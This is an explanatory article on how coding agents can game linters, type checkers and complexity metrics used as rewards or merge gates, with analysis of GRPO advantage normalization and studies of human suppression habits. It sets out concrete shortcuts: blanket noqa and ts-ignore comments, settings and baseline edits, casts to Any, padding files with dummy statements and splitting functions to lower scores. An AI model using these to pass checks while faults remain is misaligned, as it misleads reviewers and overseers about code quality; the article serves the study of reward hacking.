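# How coding agents game linters, type checkers and complexity metrics, and which of these signals hold up as rewards

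## What static checks report and how code can silence them

A static analyzer inspects source code without running it and reports what looks wrong. Linters, such as Ruff and Pylint for Python or ESLint for JavaScript, report style problems, suspicious patterns and likely bugs, each under a named rule. Type checkers, such as mypy for Python or the TypeScript compiler, check that a program uses values consistently with their declared or inferred types, for example that it doesn't add a number to a list. Complexity tools measure how much branching a function contains. The best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of decision points in a function plus one. Some tools fit more than one of these categories. Flake8, an older Python linter, bundles two rule checkers with a complexity script.

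Analyzers take little compute and need no test suite, which makes them attractive for supervising coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands in a code repository). Developers use analyzers to train these agents, to steer them while they work and to decide whether to accept their changes. But an analyzer's report depends on text that the agent can write. An agent can make a warning disappear by fixing the fault, but it can also leave the fault in place and add a comment, use a vaguer type or edit a settings file.

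### Two examples and their proper fixes

The following Python file contains two problems. The function is a variant of an example on the *Common issues and solutions* page of the documentation for mypy, a type checker.

```python
import os

def wrap(text: str) -> str:
    return "(" + text.split() + ")"
```

Ruff reports the unused import on the first line under rule F401. Mypy reports a type error on the last line because `split` returns a list of strings, and Python cannot add a list to a string. The programmer probably meant `strip`, which removes surrounding spaces and returns a string. The proper fix is to delete the import and change `split` to `strip`, after which both tools report nothing and the function works.

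The TypeScript case follows TypeScript's *Everyday Types*, a chapter of the language's handbook:

```ts
function printName(person: { first: string; last?: string }) {
  console.log(person.last.toUpperCase());
}
```

The question mark after `last` makes the last name optional. The compiler's strict mode for missing values therefore reports that `person.last` is possibly undefined, since the call would crash for anyone without a last name. A proper fix tests for the missing value first, either with an `if` or with `person.last?.toUpperCase()`, which skips the call when the last name is missing.

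These warnings differ a lot in severity. The unused import is harmless, while `wrap` fails whenever someone calls it with a string. *The Ruff Linter*, the documentation from Ruff's developer Astral, sorts the tool's rules into nine categories (still a preview feature). The first, "correctness", covers code that is plainly wrong. Later categories include security rules, which Astral deliberately biased towards false alarms, and "restriction" rules, which forbid even common constructs such as `print`. A raw count of warnings combines all of these. Some warnings describe no fault at all, so an analyzer needs a way to silence them.

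### Suppression directives

The usual off switch is a suppression directive: a comment or annotation that tells an analyzer not to report a warning. Applied to the Python file, it looks like this:

```python
import os  # noqa: F401

def wrap(text: str) -> str:
    return "(" + text.split() + ")"  # type: ignore[operator]
```

Both tools now report nothing, as they did after the proper fix, but `wrap` still crashes. The common directives differ mainly in how much they cover.

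| Directive | Analyzer | What it silences |
|---|---|---|
| `# noqa: F401` | Ruff, Flake8 | one rule on one line |
| `# noqa` | Ruff, Flake8 | every rule on one line |
| `# ruff: noqa` or `# flake8: noqa` | Ruff (Flake8 reads only the second) | every rule in the file |
| `# type: ignore[operator]` | mypy | one error code on one line |
| `# type: ignore` | mypy | every type error on the line; at the top of a module, the whole module |
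| `// @ts-ignore` | TypeScript | any error on the following line |
| `// @ts-expect-error` | TypeScript | the same, but causes an error if the line has none |
| `// eslint-disable-line no-alert` | ESLint | one rule on one line; every rule if it names none |
| `/* eslint-disable */` | ESLint | every rule until a matching enable comment, or to the end of the file |
| `// NOSONAR` | SonarQube | issues on one line |
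| `@SuppressWarnings` | Java compiler and analyzers | the named warnings in the variable, method or class that it annotates |

A blanket suppression is a directive that silences every rule on a line or in a file, rather than one named rule. In Python, leaving out a colon can create one by accident. If someone writes `# noqa F401` instead of `# noqa: F401`, Flake8 ignores the rule code and hides every error on the line, and the comment has the same effect under Ruff's specification. A blanket suppression can also hide future errors, because someone may later edit the line and introduce a serious bug that the old comment will cover. mypy's *Error codes* gives this risk of hiding other, more serious errors as the reason for naming a code. Even a named code can be broader than it looks, since `ignore[assignment]` also covers the narrower `method-assign` error.

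Ruff's `--add-noqa` command-line option automatically adds these comments to every line with a violation. Astral offers it for teams that start using the linter on an old codebase, but an agent with shell access can also run it on a file with two hundred warnings and clear them all without reading any.

Directives also differ in what happens once the error is gone. A leftover `ts-ignore` does nothing and can stay in the code for years. Josh Goldberg, who contributed `ts-expect-error` to the TypeScript compiler, describes `ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases in which the compiler is wrong. The newer `ts-expect-error` hides errors in the same way, but the compiler reports it as unused once the following line has no error, as Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) explains. This helps with cleanup but does not stop an agent from silencing a live error. Other tools treat leftover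 directives less strictly. ESLint warns about unused disable comments by default, according to its *Configure Rules* page. Ruff can report them with an optional rule, RUF100, and mypy with the option `warn_unused_ignores`, which *Python type hints* (2021), a post on managing ignore comments, recommends turning on.

Every directive is visible as text, normally at the place of the fault, so a reviewer can see it in the diff (the list of changed lines) and a text search can count it. Flake8 can run with `--disable-noqa`, which reports the hidden errors without any edit to the code, and SonarSource's *Tracking in-line suppression comments* lists rules that report suppression comments. A text search must cover every spelling, however. In ESLint, the comment `/* eslint no-alert: "off" */` switches a rule off for the file, and a search for "eslint-disable" will not find it.

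### Settings files and baselines

An agent can also silence a check without editing the source file, by changing the tool's configuration. Ruff can be set to ignore rules across the whole project or only in files matching a path pattern, and mypy can disable error codes for single modules. In ESLint, when two configuration entries set the same rule, the later one overrides the earlier, so a few lines at the end can undo a strict policy at the top. Turning off `strictNullChecks`, the option that makes the compiler look for missing values, removes the TypeScript warning above from every file in the project.

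One such change lowers an ESLint rule's severity from "error" to "warn". ESLint still prints the rule's violations, but only violations at the "error" level make it exit with a failure code. A build that checks only the exit code will then accept code it rejected before the change.

A settings change often applies to the whole project, including code that nobody has written yet. It appears as a line in a configuration file, possibly far from the code it exempts. Some tools also let developers limit and explain a suppression. Salesforce's *Suppress Violations*, the manual page for an analyzer that runs ESLint and other engines, describes suppressions by file or folder, with an optional cap on the number of violations and an optional written reason. One of its examples silences two complexity rules for a folder of controllers, up to 50 violations, and gives old technical debt as the reason.

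A baseline file applies the same idea more selectively. It records a project's existing violations so that the analyzer tolerates them and reports new ones. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) presents this for teams that want to enable a strict rule in a codebase with many old violations. The command `eslint --suppress-all` writes the number of violations of each rule in each source file to `eslint-suppressions.json` and leaves the source code unchanged. If a file later exceeds its count for a rule, ESLint reports all the file's violations of that rule, because the counts don't identify which ones are new.

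Because the baseline stores counts, ESLint can miss new violations. If the baseline allows two violations of a rule in a file, an agent can fix one and add another, and ESLint reports neither because the total is still two. The agent can also run `--suppress-all` again, which adds all current violations to the baseline. An honest repair, however, can cause a failure. ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* says that the program exits with an error if the baseline still lists violations that no longer occur, until someone removes those entries with `--prune-suppressions`.

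In *Bulk Suppressions*, Kevin Yang explains why TikTok built an earlier version of the feature and kept its entries out of the source. His team wanted disable comments to stay rare so that reviewers would ask for a justification whenever they saw one. Thousands of machine-written comments would have weakened that habit. TikTok's version recorded the function or class containing a violation instead of keeping a count, so it also suppressed a second violation of the same rule in the same function. Yang accepted this because he saw bulk suppression as a statistical matter anyway. That seems reasonable for legacy code, but less so when the new violation comes from a program that is trying to produce an empty report.

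How a tool starts the linter can determine whether a baseline applies. Before version 10.1.0, only ESLint's command line read the suppressions file. Since that version, programs that call ESLint through its programming interface can opt in to using the file (ESLint, 2026). The same code can therefore show no violations on the command line and dozens in an editor or a training script. ESLint keeps suppressed violations in a separate field of its results, so a script can still count them.

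### Type loosening

Type loosening silences a type checker without a directive or a settings change. It replaces a precise type with one that accepts almost anything, so the checker has nothing to report. In TypeScript, that type is usually `any`. If a programmer declares the parameter in `printName` as `person: any`, the function can read any property of `person` and call any method on it without a compiler error.

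A narrower trick is the type assertion, or cast, in which the programmer declares a value's type. TypeScript rejects a cast between unrelated types, such as `"hello" as number`, but accepts it in two steps, as `"hello" as any as number`. An agent can learn a similar workaround from the error message for the rejected cast, which describes a conversion through the type `unknown` for programmers who are sure of what they are doing. The shortest assertion is an exclamation mark. In `person.last!.toUpperCase()`, it asserts that the last name exists, so the code compiles. The proper fix, `?.`, differs by one character, but the version with `!` crashes when the last name is missing, which is the case the compiler warned about. The compiler removes all these assertions from its output, so they are not checked at run time either.

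Python has close equivalents. *Python type hints* (2021), a post on Python's `cast` function, declares the number 1 to be a string and then tries to convert it to upper case. mypy finds no error, but the program crashes when it runs. Deleting an annotation can also hide an error. If `def wrap(text) -> str:` replaces the original first line, mypy gives `text` the type `Any` and accepts the faulty addition. If the return annotation is deleted too, mypy skips the function body by default.

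Values computed from an `Any` value usually become `Any` too, and mypy's *Dynamically typed code* warns that the type may spread through a program and weaken checking elsewhere. A directive on one line doesn't spread this way. Mypy's `object` type also accepts every value, but it doesn't weaken checking like `Any` does, because the checker permits only operations that work on all values.

Loosened types are harder to detect than suppression comments, because `any` and `cast` also occur in sound code and a missing annotation leaves no word to search for. Options such as TypeScript's `noImplicitAny` and mypy's `--disallow-untyped-defs` catch omitted types but not an explicit `any`. mypy also skips code it considers unreachable, including the body of an `if not TYPE_CHECKING:` block, which Python runs normally. If a module has a stub file, a separate file of type declarations, mypy reads the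 stub and ignores the implementation.

### How analyzer output reaches an agent

An analyzer reward is a training reward that developers compute wholly or partly from an analyzer's output. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score penalizes warnings, training also makes whatever lowered the warning count more likely, and the trained model carries that tendency into other repositories and tasks.

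In-run feedback means analyzer reports that appear in an agent's context, the text it reads as it works. For example, the agent runs ESLint, or the surrounding software runs it after each edit, and the agent takes the messages into account in its next step. This feedback can change a session a great deal, but its influence ends with the session because no training algorithm updates the model's weights.

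A merge gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it can enter the codebase. ESLint's documentation gives enforcing such a gate as a typical reason for setting a rule to "error". Passing or failing the gate does not itself change the model. If the agent receives the failure report and tries again, the report becomes in-run feedback.

The separation holds only as long as nobody trains on the results. If a company fine-tunes its next model on sessions whose changes passed the gate, the analyzer's verdict works as a reward. However, an agent's use of `# noqa` to get past a gate does not by itself show that an analyzer reward produced the habit. The agent may have learned it from human-written code, which contains plenty of such comments, or from a reward unrelated to linters.

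Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if a model's training reward falls with every Ruff warning, the model hacks that reward when it appends `# noqa` to the offending lines and leaves the faults in place. An agent with fixed weights can make the same edit to pass a merge gate. The code is still no better, but the edit does not make the model more likely to do the same in the next session.

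## How each score can rise while the code stays the same

Developers usually reduce an analyzer's report to a single number before they use it as a reward or a gate. That number depends on the faults in the code, but it can also depend on the length of the file, how the code is divided into functions, and how precise the type declarations are, all of which an agent controls.

### Pylint's score and the number of statements

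Pylint ends each run with a score out of 10. Pylint's *Standard Checkers*, the reference page for its options, gives the default formula, which in simplified form is:

```
score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactor + convention) / statements
```

"Refactor" messages point to awkward structure, and "convention" messages point to breaches of style. In the current version of the formula, the score cannot fall below 0, and it is 0 if Pylint encounters a fatal problem. Older Pylint documentation gives the formula without these conditions, so a bad enough file could score below 0.

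Consider a file with 20 statements and four warnings.

| Edit | Statements | Warnings counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 4 | 8.0 |
| fix one warning | 20 | 3 | 8.5 |
| add 20 clean, useless statements | 40 | 4 | 9.0 |
| suppress all four warnings | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| fix all four warnings | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| delete 10 clean but redundant statements | 10 | 4 | 6.0 |

Adding 20 useless statements raises the score as much as fixing two of the warnings. Each added statement raises it less than the one before, so the file would need 400 statements to reach 9.9 and could never reach 10 this way. The last row shows the reverse, where an agent improves the file by removing ten redundant statements and loses two points.

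The floor at 0 makes dilution more attractive in very bad files. A file with ten statements and three errors would score −5 without the floor, so its reported score is 0. Fixing one error raises the unfloored score to 0, which leaves the reported score unchanged. Adding 20 clean statements instead raises the reported score to 5.0.

The padding must not trigger messages of its own. Pylint flags several kinds of useless statement, including an unnecessary `pass`, a string on a line by itself and an expression whose value is never used. But its default options allow unused global variables, as well as unused local variables whose names begin with an underscore. Twenty lines from `PAD_1 = 0` to `PAD_20 = 0` at the top of a module should therefore trigger no messages.

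Suppressing a message is simpler and raises the score more. A comment such as `# pylint: disable=unused-import` removes the message from Pylint's count. Pylint can report the suppression with a notice, described in *suppressed-message / I0020*. The notice is off by default, and turning it on doesn't change the score because the default formula leaves out informational messages. Pylint also doesn't issue the notice for messages turned off in a settings file. Developers can replace the formula with one that uses the count of informational messages.

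Teams can also use the score as a pass/fail check, because Pylint's `--fail-under` option makes the program exit with an error when the score is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, the file above fails at first and passes after the padding. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also trained models on the score in *Beyond Execution*, dividing it by 10 to get a reward between 0 and 1.

### Complexity and function boundaries

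Cyclomatic complexity belongs to a function, so an agent can lower it by changing where functions begin and end. Suppose a function that imports orders has 17 decision points and therefore a complexity of 18. An agent moves 15 of the decisions into three new functions:

```python
def import_order(row):            # 2 decisions remain: complexity 3
    row = _check_fields(row)      # 5 decisions: complexity 6
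    row = _apply_discounts(row)   # 5 decisions: complexity 6
    row = _choose_shipping(row)   # 5 decisions: complexity 6
    ...
```

The program does the same thing as before and makes the same decisions. Most summaries of its complexity change anyway.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of each function | 18 | 6, 6, 6, 3 |
| Maximum | 18 | 6 |
| Mean | 18 | 5.25 |
| Sum | 18 | 21 |
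| Sum of (complexity minus one) | 17 | 17 |

A function with *d* decisions has complexity *d* + 1, so the last row, which subtracts one from each function's complexity and adds up the results, gives the total number of decisions in the program. Function extraction doesn't change this total, because it only moves decisions from one function to another and the new call is not itself a decision. The plain sum of complexities also counts one for each function, so each extraction raises it by one, here from 18 to 21 after three extractions.

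In practice, extracting a function sometimes changes the total. If the extracted lines contained an early `return`, the original function may need a new `if` to check whether to stop, which adds a decision. If one new function replaces two copies of the same code, the total falls and the program is simpler. The total can also fall when an agent replaces a chain of `if` statements with a lookup table. That may be an improvement, but some of the logic has moved into data that the measure doesn't cover.

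Linters usually report complexity only above a limit, which is 10 by default in Pylint. The original function exceeds this limit, but none of the four new ones does. Extraction can cause other messages, however, because Pylint also reports functions with more than five arguments, and a piece cut from the middle of a long function may need many of that function's variables passed in.

A score for a whole codebase has to combine the functions somehow. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, use an erosion index, which they adapted from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The index is the share of a codebase's size-weighted complexity that sits in functions above a complexity threshold:

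```
                sum of c × √n over functions with c above the threshold
erosion index = -------------------------------------------------------
                sum of c × √n over all functions
```

Here *c* is a function's cyclomatic complexity and *n* is its number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments. Chapados and colleagues set the threshold at 10 and exclude test code.

If the import function has 100 lines and is the whole codebase, its weight is 18 × √100 = 180. Its complexity of 18 is above the threshold of 10, so all of that weight counts and the index is 180/180 = 1. If each of the four functions has 25 lines after the split, their weights are 30, 30, 30 and 15, which add up to 105. None of them has a complexity above 10, so the index is 0/105 = 0.

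The threshold can also hide a real improvement. If a programmer deletes six unnecessary decisions from the 17, the function's complexity falls from 18 to 12, which is still above 10, so the index stays at 1. But moving one decision from a function with complexity 11 into a new function leaves two functions with complexities of 10 and 2, and removes all of the original function's weight from the numerator.

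Chapados and colleagues point out that splitting functions can lower the index without simplifying control flow. When they merged single-use functions back into their callers, more than half of the drop they had measured disappeared for three of their four models. A split can still be useful, since a reader may prefer a function called `_check_fields` that does one thing and that a test can call directly. But an agent could get the same numbers by cutting the original at every 25th line and calling the pieces `_part_1` to `_part_4`.

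### Type errors and the number of checks

A type-error count records failed checks and leaves out how many checks the tool made. An agent can therefore bring the count to zero by giving the checker less to check. In this Python function, the programmer has misspelled `discount` and `shipping`:

```python
def invoice_total(order: Order) -> float:
    subtotal = order.price * order.quantity
    discount = order.customer.discont
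    return subtotal - discount + order.shiping
```

The function reads an attribute five times. Each time, mypy checks the name against the declared types, and it reports two errors. If the program calls `invoice_total` in ten places, mypy also checks at each call that the argument is an `Order`. Two of these 15 checks fail.

If an agent changes `order: Order` to `order: Any`, mypy reports no errors, but it also no longer makes any of the 15 checks. The function still crashes at the first misspelled name. Mypy also now accepts calls such as `invoice_total("abc")`, which it would have rejected before.

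Suppression comments would have disabled fewer checks here. Adding `# type: ignore[attr-defined]` to the two faulty lines would also bring the error count to zero, but mypy would still check the two attributes on the first line of the body and all ten calls. A reward that penalizes suppression comments and otherwise only counts type errors could therefore push an agent towards the worse shortcut.

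The error count can also get worse when an agent improves the code. By default, mypy skips the bodies of unannotated functions, so it reports no errors for a version of `invoice_total` without types. Adding the correct types exposes both misspellings and raises the count from 0 to 2, although the program's behavior doesn't change.

### When training favors the shortcut

A model learns a shortcut only if it tries the shortcut during training and gets more reward from it than from the alternatives. Suppressing a warning with a comment has an advantage here because the comment doesn't change what the program does, so it can't break a test the way a real repair can.

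Suppose an attempt earns 1 point for passing the tests plus 0.1 times its lint score, which is the Pylint score divided by 10. An attempt that passes the tests but leaves the four warnings in the file above earns 1.08. Suppressing the warnings raises that to 1.10. Repairing them also earns 1.10 if the tests still pass, but only 0.10 if the repair breaks them, so on average it earns 1.10 minus the probability of breaking the tests. If that probability exceeds 2%, repairing the warnings earns less on average than ignoring them, and suppressing them earns the most.

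How strongly training acts on such differences depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the others. It turns each reward into an advantage, a number that determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the usual formula:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
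```

Suppose four attempts all pass the tests, and the fourth differs from the others only in suppressing its warnings, which raises its lint score from 0.8 to 1.0. If passing earns 1 and the lint score has a weight of 0.1, the first three attempts each get a reward of 1.08 and the fourth gets 1.10. The mean is 1.085, so the first three deviate from it by −0.005 and the fourth by +0.015. Dividing these deviations by the standard deviation, about 0.0087, gives advantages of about −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth.

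Raising the lint weight to 1 multiplies both the deviations and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay at −0.58 and +1.73. The size of the difference in lint scores cancels in the same way, so the fourth attempt would still have received +1.73 if it had scored 0.81 instead of 1.0. When attempts tie on the rest of the reward, a lint term given a small weight to act only as a tie-breaker therefore produces as strong a training signal as one with a large weight.

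The exact values depend on the implementation. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which gives −0.5 and +1.5 for this group. It also adds 0.0001 to the denominator to prevent division by zero, so the weight no longer cancels exactly. This matters only when the weight is tiny. At a weight of 0.001, the fourth attempt's advantage halves to 0.75.

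The same cancellation occurs when all four attempts fail the tests, so training then rewards the model for suppressing warnings in code that doesn't work. When some attempts pass and others fail, the advantages depend mostly on the test results. Suppose two attempts pass and two fail, and all have a lint score of 0.8 except one failing attempt that suppresses its warnings. With a lint weight of 0.1, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.98 and the other failing attempt gets −1.02, so suppression makes little difference. The pressure to suppress should therefore be greatest on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. As the model improves during training, there are more tasks that it always solves.

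A proper repair gets the same credit as a suppression. If one attempt suppresses the warnings, another fixes their causes and two do neither, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Which behavior becomes more common then depends largely on how often the model tries each one and how often its repairs break something.

Researchers have described this cancellation for other secondary rewards, where the algebra is the same as for a lint score. *APR* (2026) describes it for a penalty on long answers, whose coefficient loses its effect when every answer in a group is correct. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same effect for a reward that shrinks as a model reasons for longer. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), the coefficient of an auxiliary reward approximately cancels when all answers in a group agree, but generally not in mixed groups.

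Several variants of GRPO at least partly avoid the problem. The table gives the suppressing attempt's advantage in the group where all four attempts pass the tests.

| Algorithm | What it changes | Advantage at lint weight 0.1 | At lint weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | doesn't divide by the standard deviation | +0.015 | +0.15 |
| MaxRL | divides by the group mean instead | +0.014 | +0.08 |
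| DAPO | drops groups that all pass or all fail | none | none |
| GDPO | normalizes each reward separately, then applies the weights | +0.17 before a final rescaling | +1.73 before a final rescaling |

Dr. GRPO is the most direct fix, and *Learning When to Think* makes the same change. The suppressing attempt still gets a positive advantage, but a small weight on the lint term now keeps that advantage small. MaxRL, which *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares with other variants, works about as well when every attempt passes the tests. But when every attempt fails, the lint term is the only reward left and its weight cancels again, so the suppressing attempt gets an advantage of about +0.18 at any weight.

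According to *APR*, DAPO avoids the problem by leaving out groups whose rewards differ only in answer length. For code, the filter must use only the test results. A filter that drops only groups with identical total rewards will keep the group in the example, because the suppression makes the totals differ.

*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately so that different combinations of rewards don't produce the same advantage. The lint weight keeps its effect within the group, but the size of the lint difference still cancels out, so a lint score of 0.81 counts as much as 1.0. Olaleye and colleagues note that this method gives extra weight to a reward that varies little within a group. GDPO then normalizes the advantages across the whole training batch. If most groups in the batch differ only in their lint scores, this step enlarges the lint signal again.

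Olaleye and colleagues' own method normalizes each reward across the batch and corrects for correlations between rewards. This avoids inflating lint differences within a unanimous group, but it can make a lightly weighted reward count negatively. With weights of 1 for tests and 0.1 for lint, their formula makes lint count negatively once the correlation between the two rewards exceeds about 0.2. The model would then learn to write code with more warnings. They observed such a reversal in a math experiment, where the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

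Leaving out the division by the standard deviation seems to do little harm. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a small model trained for 80 steps on math problems reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs with Dr. GRPO, against 0.526 with the standard version. These differences are no larger than ordinary variation between runs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division helped when the reward was a noisy score that varied from answer to answer, and had little effect when the reward was sparse and free of noise. A lint score also varies from attempt to attempt and contains false alarms, so it is probably closer to the noisy case. But these experiments did not use lint rewards, and no choice of normalization gives suppressing a warning a lower score than repairing the code.

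### The shortcuts as cases of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the measure.
- **Extremal:** optimization reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
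- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent whose goals differ from those of the person setting the measure breaks the link.

Suppression fits the adversarial variant, specifically the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In this subtype, an agent rewarded for a measure finds another cause of that measure, one that had been constant or that nobody had considered. A warning count depends on both the faults in the code and the comments that suppress warnings. The count measures faults tolerably well while such comments are rare, but much less well once an agent can earn a reward by adding them. Padding a file to raise its Pylint score works the same way, with the number of statements as the neglected cause.

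The label can apply even if the model planned nothing. Early in training, a suppression comment may appear in one attempt by chance, and GRPO merely selects that attempt. The model looks like an agent working against the measure only after training has made such comments common.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models optimized against a learned reward. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward. Manipulating a linter takes far less ability, since a model only has to add `# noqa` to a line.

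Function extraction is harder to classify. Function boundaries are another neglected cause of the score, which again suggests the cobra effect. But moderate splitting often accompanies careful design, and that relationship may break down only when an agent takes splitting too far, which is the extremal variant. For example, an agent could split the 17 decisions in the import function into 17 functions with one decision each. No function would then have a complexity above 2, but a reader would have to jump through 17 places to follow a single import. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent told to maximize test coverage writes tests that run every line without testing the logic.

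Type loosening combines the cobra effect with an extremal effect. Among precisely typed programs, fewer type errors probably mean fewer faults, but when every value has the type `Any`, the count is close to zero whatever the code does. Manheim and Garrabrant give the comparable example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit.

The regressional variant occurs even if the model takes no shortcuts. Some lint warnings are false alarms, so the attempt with the best score may simply have avoided patterns that the linter wrongly flags. This makes the reward noisier but does not teach the model to hide faults.

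El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A comment that hides an unused import from the linter is close to the weak form, because the program is no worse than before. Type loosening is closer to the strong form, because the old errors remain and the checker will also miss new ones that it would have caught before the agent changed the types.

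## When suppressing a warning is legitimate

The suppressions in the examples so far hid real faults, but programmers also write suppression comments when the analyzer is wrong, the team disagrees with a rule, or a repair can wait. Some researchers have also designed agents to suppress warnings. Knowing how often people suppress warnings and why helps us judge whether an agent is cheating.

### How many warnings developers suppress

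*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint. That is 1.1 per 1,000 lines, across about 6.7 million lines. The comments were unevenly spread, with none in 14 of the projects and 3,200 in one, Salt. The count excludes rules that developers turn off in settings files, which 26 of the projects use.

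About 36% of the suppressed warnings were about conventions such as naming, 18% about code that catches too broad a class of errors, and 14% about unused code. Likely bugs and runtime errors accounted for 10%, complexity for 6% and security for 0.5%. These shares partly reflect how often Pylint raises each kind of warning, so they don't prove that developers are more reluctant to suppress warnings about bugs.

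Hu and colleagues also examined 46 Java and JavaScript projects by software engineering students, who used Checkstyle, PMD and ESLint. They counted a warning as suppressed if the students left it unfixed and justified this in a report. They found 61 suppressions in Java, nearly all for warnings about conventions, and 179 in JavaScript, roughly half for warnings about undefined names.

For ten of the Python projects, Hu and colleagues traced the suppression comments through the version history. The number of suppressions generally rose over time. Sudden jumps came mostly from cleanups, in which developers fixed some warnings and suppressed the rest. In one such commit, developers of the dvc project added 55 suppressions. Sudden drops often came from deleting large amounts of code. Many suppressions disappeared within a year, but some added to the yapf project in 2015 were still there in 2023.

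Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions of these ten projects, 952 (50.8%) silenced no warning. In some cases a programmer had fixed the fault and forgotten to remove the comment. In others Pylint's developers had renamed the rule, which left 99 comments using the old name `broad-except`.

Old comments can also start hiding new warnings. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression later covered more warnings, at least 184 in total. In one test file, a comment at the top first silenced three warnings about one private attribute and later 56 more about a different one. File-level comments caused 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up only 104 of the 1,873 suppressions.

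### Why developers suppress them

To find the reasons, Hu and colleagues read commits and their discussions, wrote to developers (11 replied) and used the students' justifications. This gave them reasons for 446 suppressed warnings, some of which had more than one. False positives, warnings that were wrong about the code, accounted for 34% of the reasons. Developers' own decisions accounted for 27%, mostly because a team preferred its own coding conventions. Another 21% came from badly chosen settings. For example, the students' review platform flagged functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 4, and raising this limit to 10 would have removed such warnings without suppression comments in the code.

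The share of false positives depends heavily on the student projects. PMD's parser mishandled the JavaScript keywords `async` and `await`, and this one defect produced 51 of the 158 false positives. In the Python projects alone, false positives accounted for 31% of the reasons for suppression and developers' decisions for 49%.

*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) reports a much lower figure for Java. The researchers searched 1,425 open-source projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, two analyzers that look for bug patterns. Of these, 168 suppressed warnings in configuration files and 91 with annotations in the code. Two of the researchers read the code behind 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 annotations, and sorted them by purpose.

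| Category | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| Technical debt | 101 (27%) | 116 (34%) |
| – easy to fix | 53 | 96 |
| – needs major restructuring | 48 | 20 |
| Unactionable | 250 (68%) | 209 (61%) |
| – wrong assumption by the tool | 148 | 115 |
| – test code | 25 | 55 |
| – outside the scope of the analysis | 77 | 39 |

(The paper prints 101 as the number of technical-debt annotations, but its two subcategories add up to 116, which also matches the printed 34%.)

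Technical debt here means that the warning was correct and the developers ignored it. "Unactionable" means that the code matches the pattern the tool looks for but needs no change. For example, FindBugs warns about a Java class that defines its own `equals` method without a matching `hashCode`, which can make the class misbehave in hash tables. That warning is unactionable in a project that never uses the class in a hash table.

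Much of the gap between 4–5% and 34% comes from different definitions of a false positive. Liargkovas and colleagues count a warning as one only if the tool misidentified the pattern. Including warnings based on the tool's wrong assumptions raises their shares to 45% for configuration files and 38% for annotations, slightly above Hu and colleagues' 34%.

The two studies differ more on technical debt. The nearest categories in Hu and colleagues' data, unfinished code and repairs that weren't worth the effort, make up 11% of the reasons. The students had an incentive to fix every useful warning, which would lower that number. Developers explaining their own suppressions may also judge them less harshly than outside readers do. Still, a sizeable minority of human suppressions hide correct warnings. An agent that suppresses some correct warnings is behaving much like the people whose code it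 learned from, though that doesn't justify the habit.

### CodeCureAgent: fix or suppress

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents an agent that decides whether to fix or suppress each warning from SonarQube, a code-quality analyzer. The agent handles one warning at a time, in three steps.

First, a classification agent reads the rule's documentation and searches the project for relevant code. It then assesses whether the warning is correct in this case, whether the developer may have violated the rule on purpose, and whether a repair is possible without breaking something. Finally, it labels the warning a true or false positive and gives a reason.

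A second agent then repairs the true positives and suppresses the false ones. The prompt recommends `//NOSONAR` over `@SuppressWarnings`, because an annotation on a whole class could hide later warnings. This is a compromise, since `//NOSONAR` suppresses every warning on its line.

Finally, a program builds the project, runs SonarQube again to check that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. If any check fails, the second agent gets the error report and tries again.

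One of its suppressions involves a method called `compareNewerIsGreater`, which works by calling the opposite comparison with its arguments swapped. SonarQube flagged the swap as a probable mistake. The agent looked up where the project uses both methods, concluded that the swap was deliberate, and added a comment:

```java
return compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1); //NOSONAR Intentional param inversion
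```

Fixing this warning would have introduced a bug. So would removing a private field that SonarQube flagged as unused, because code generated by a library used it. SonarQube's developers later corrected that false positive.

Joos and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It classified 696 warnings as true and 304 as false, and 968 of its edits passed all three checks. On average, each warning cost about 3 cents and took about 4.4 minutes.

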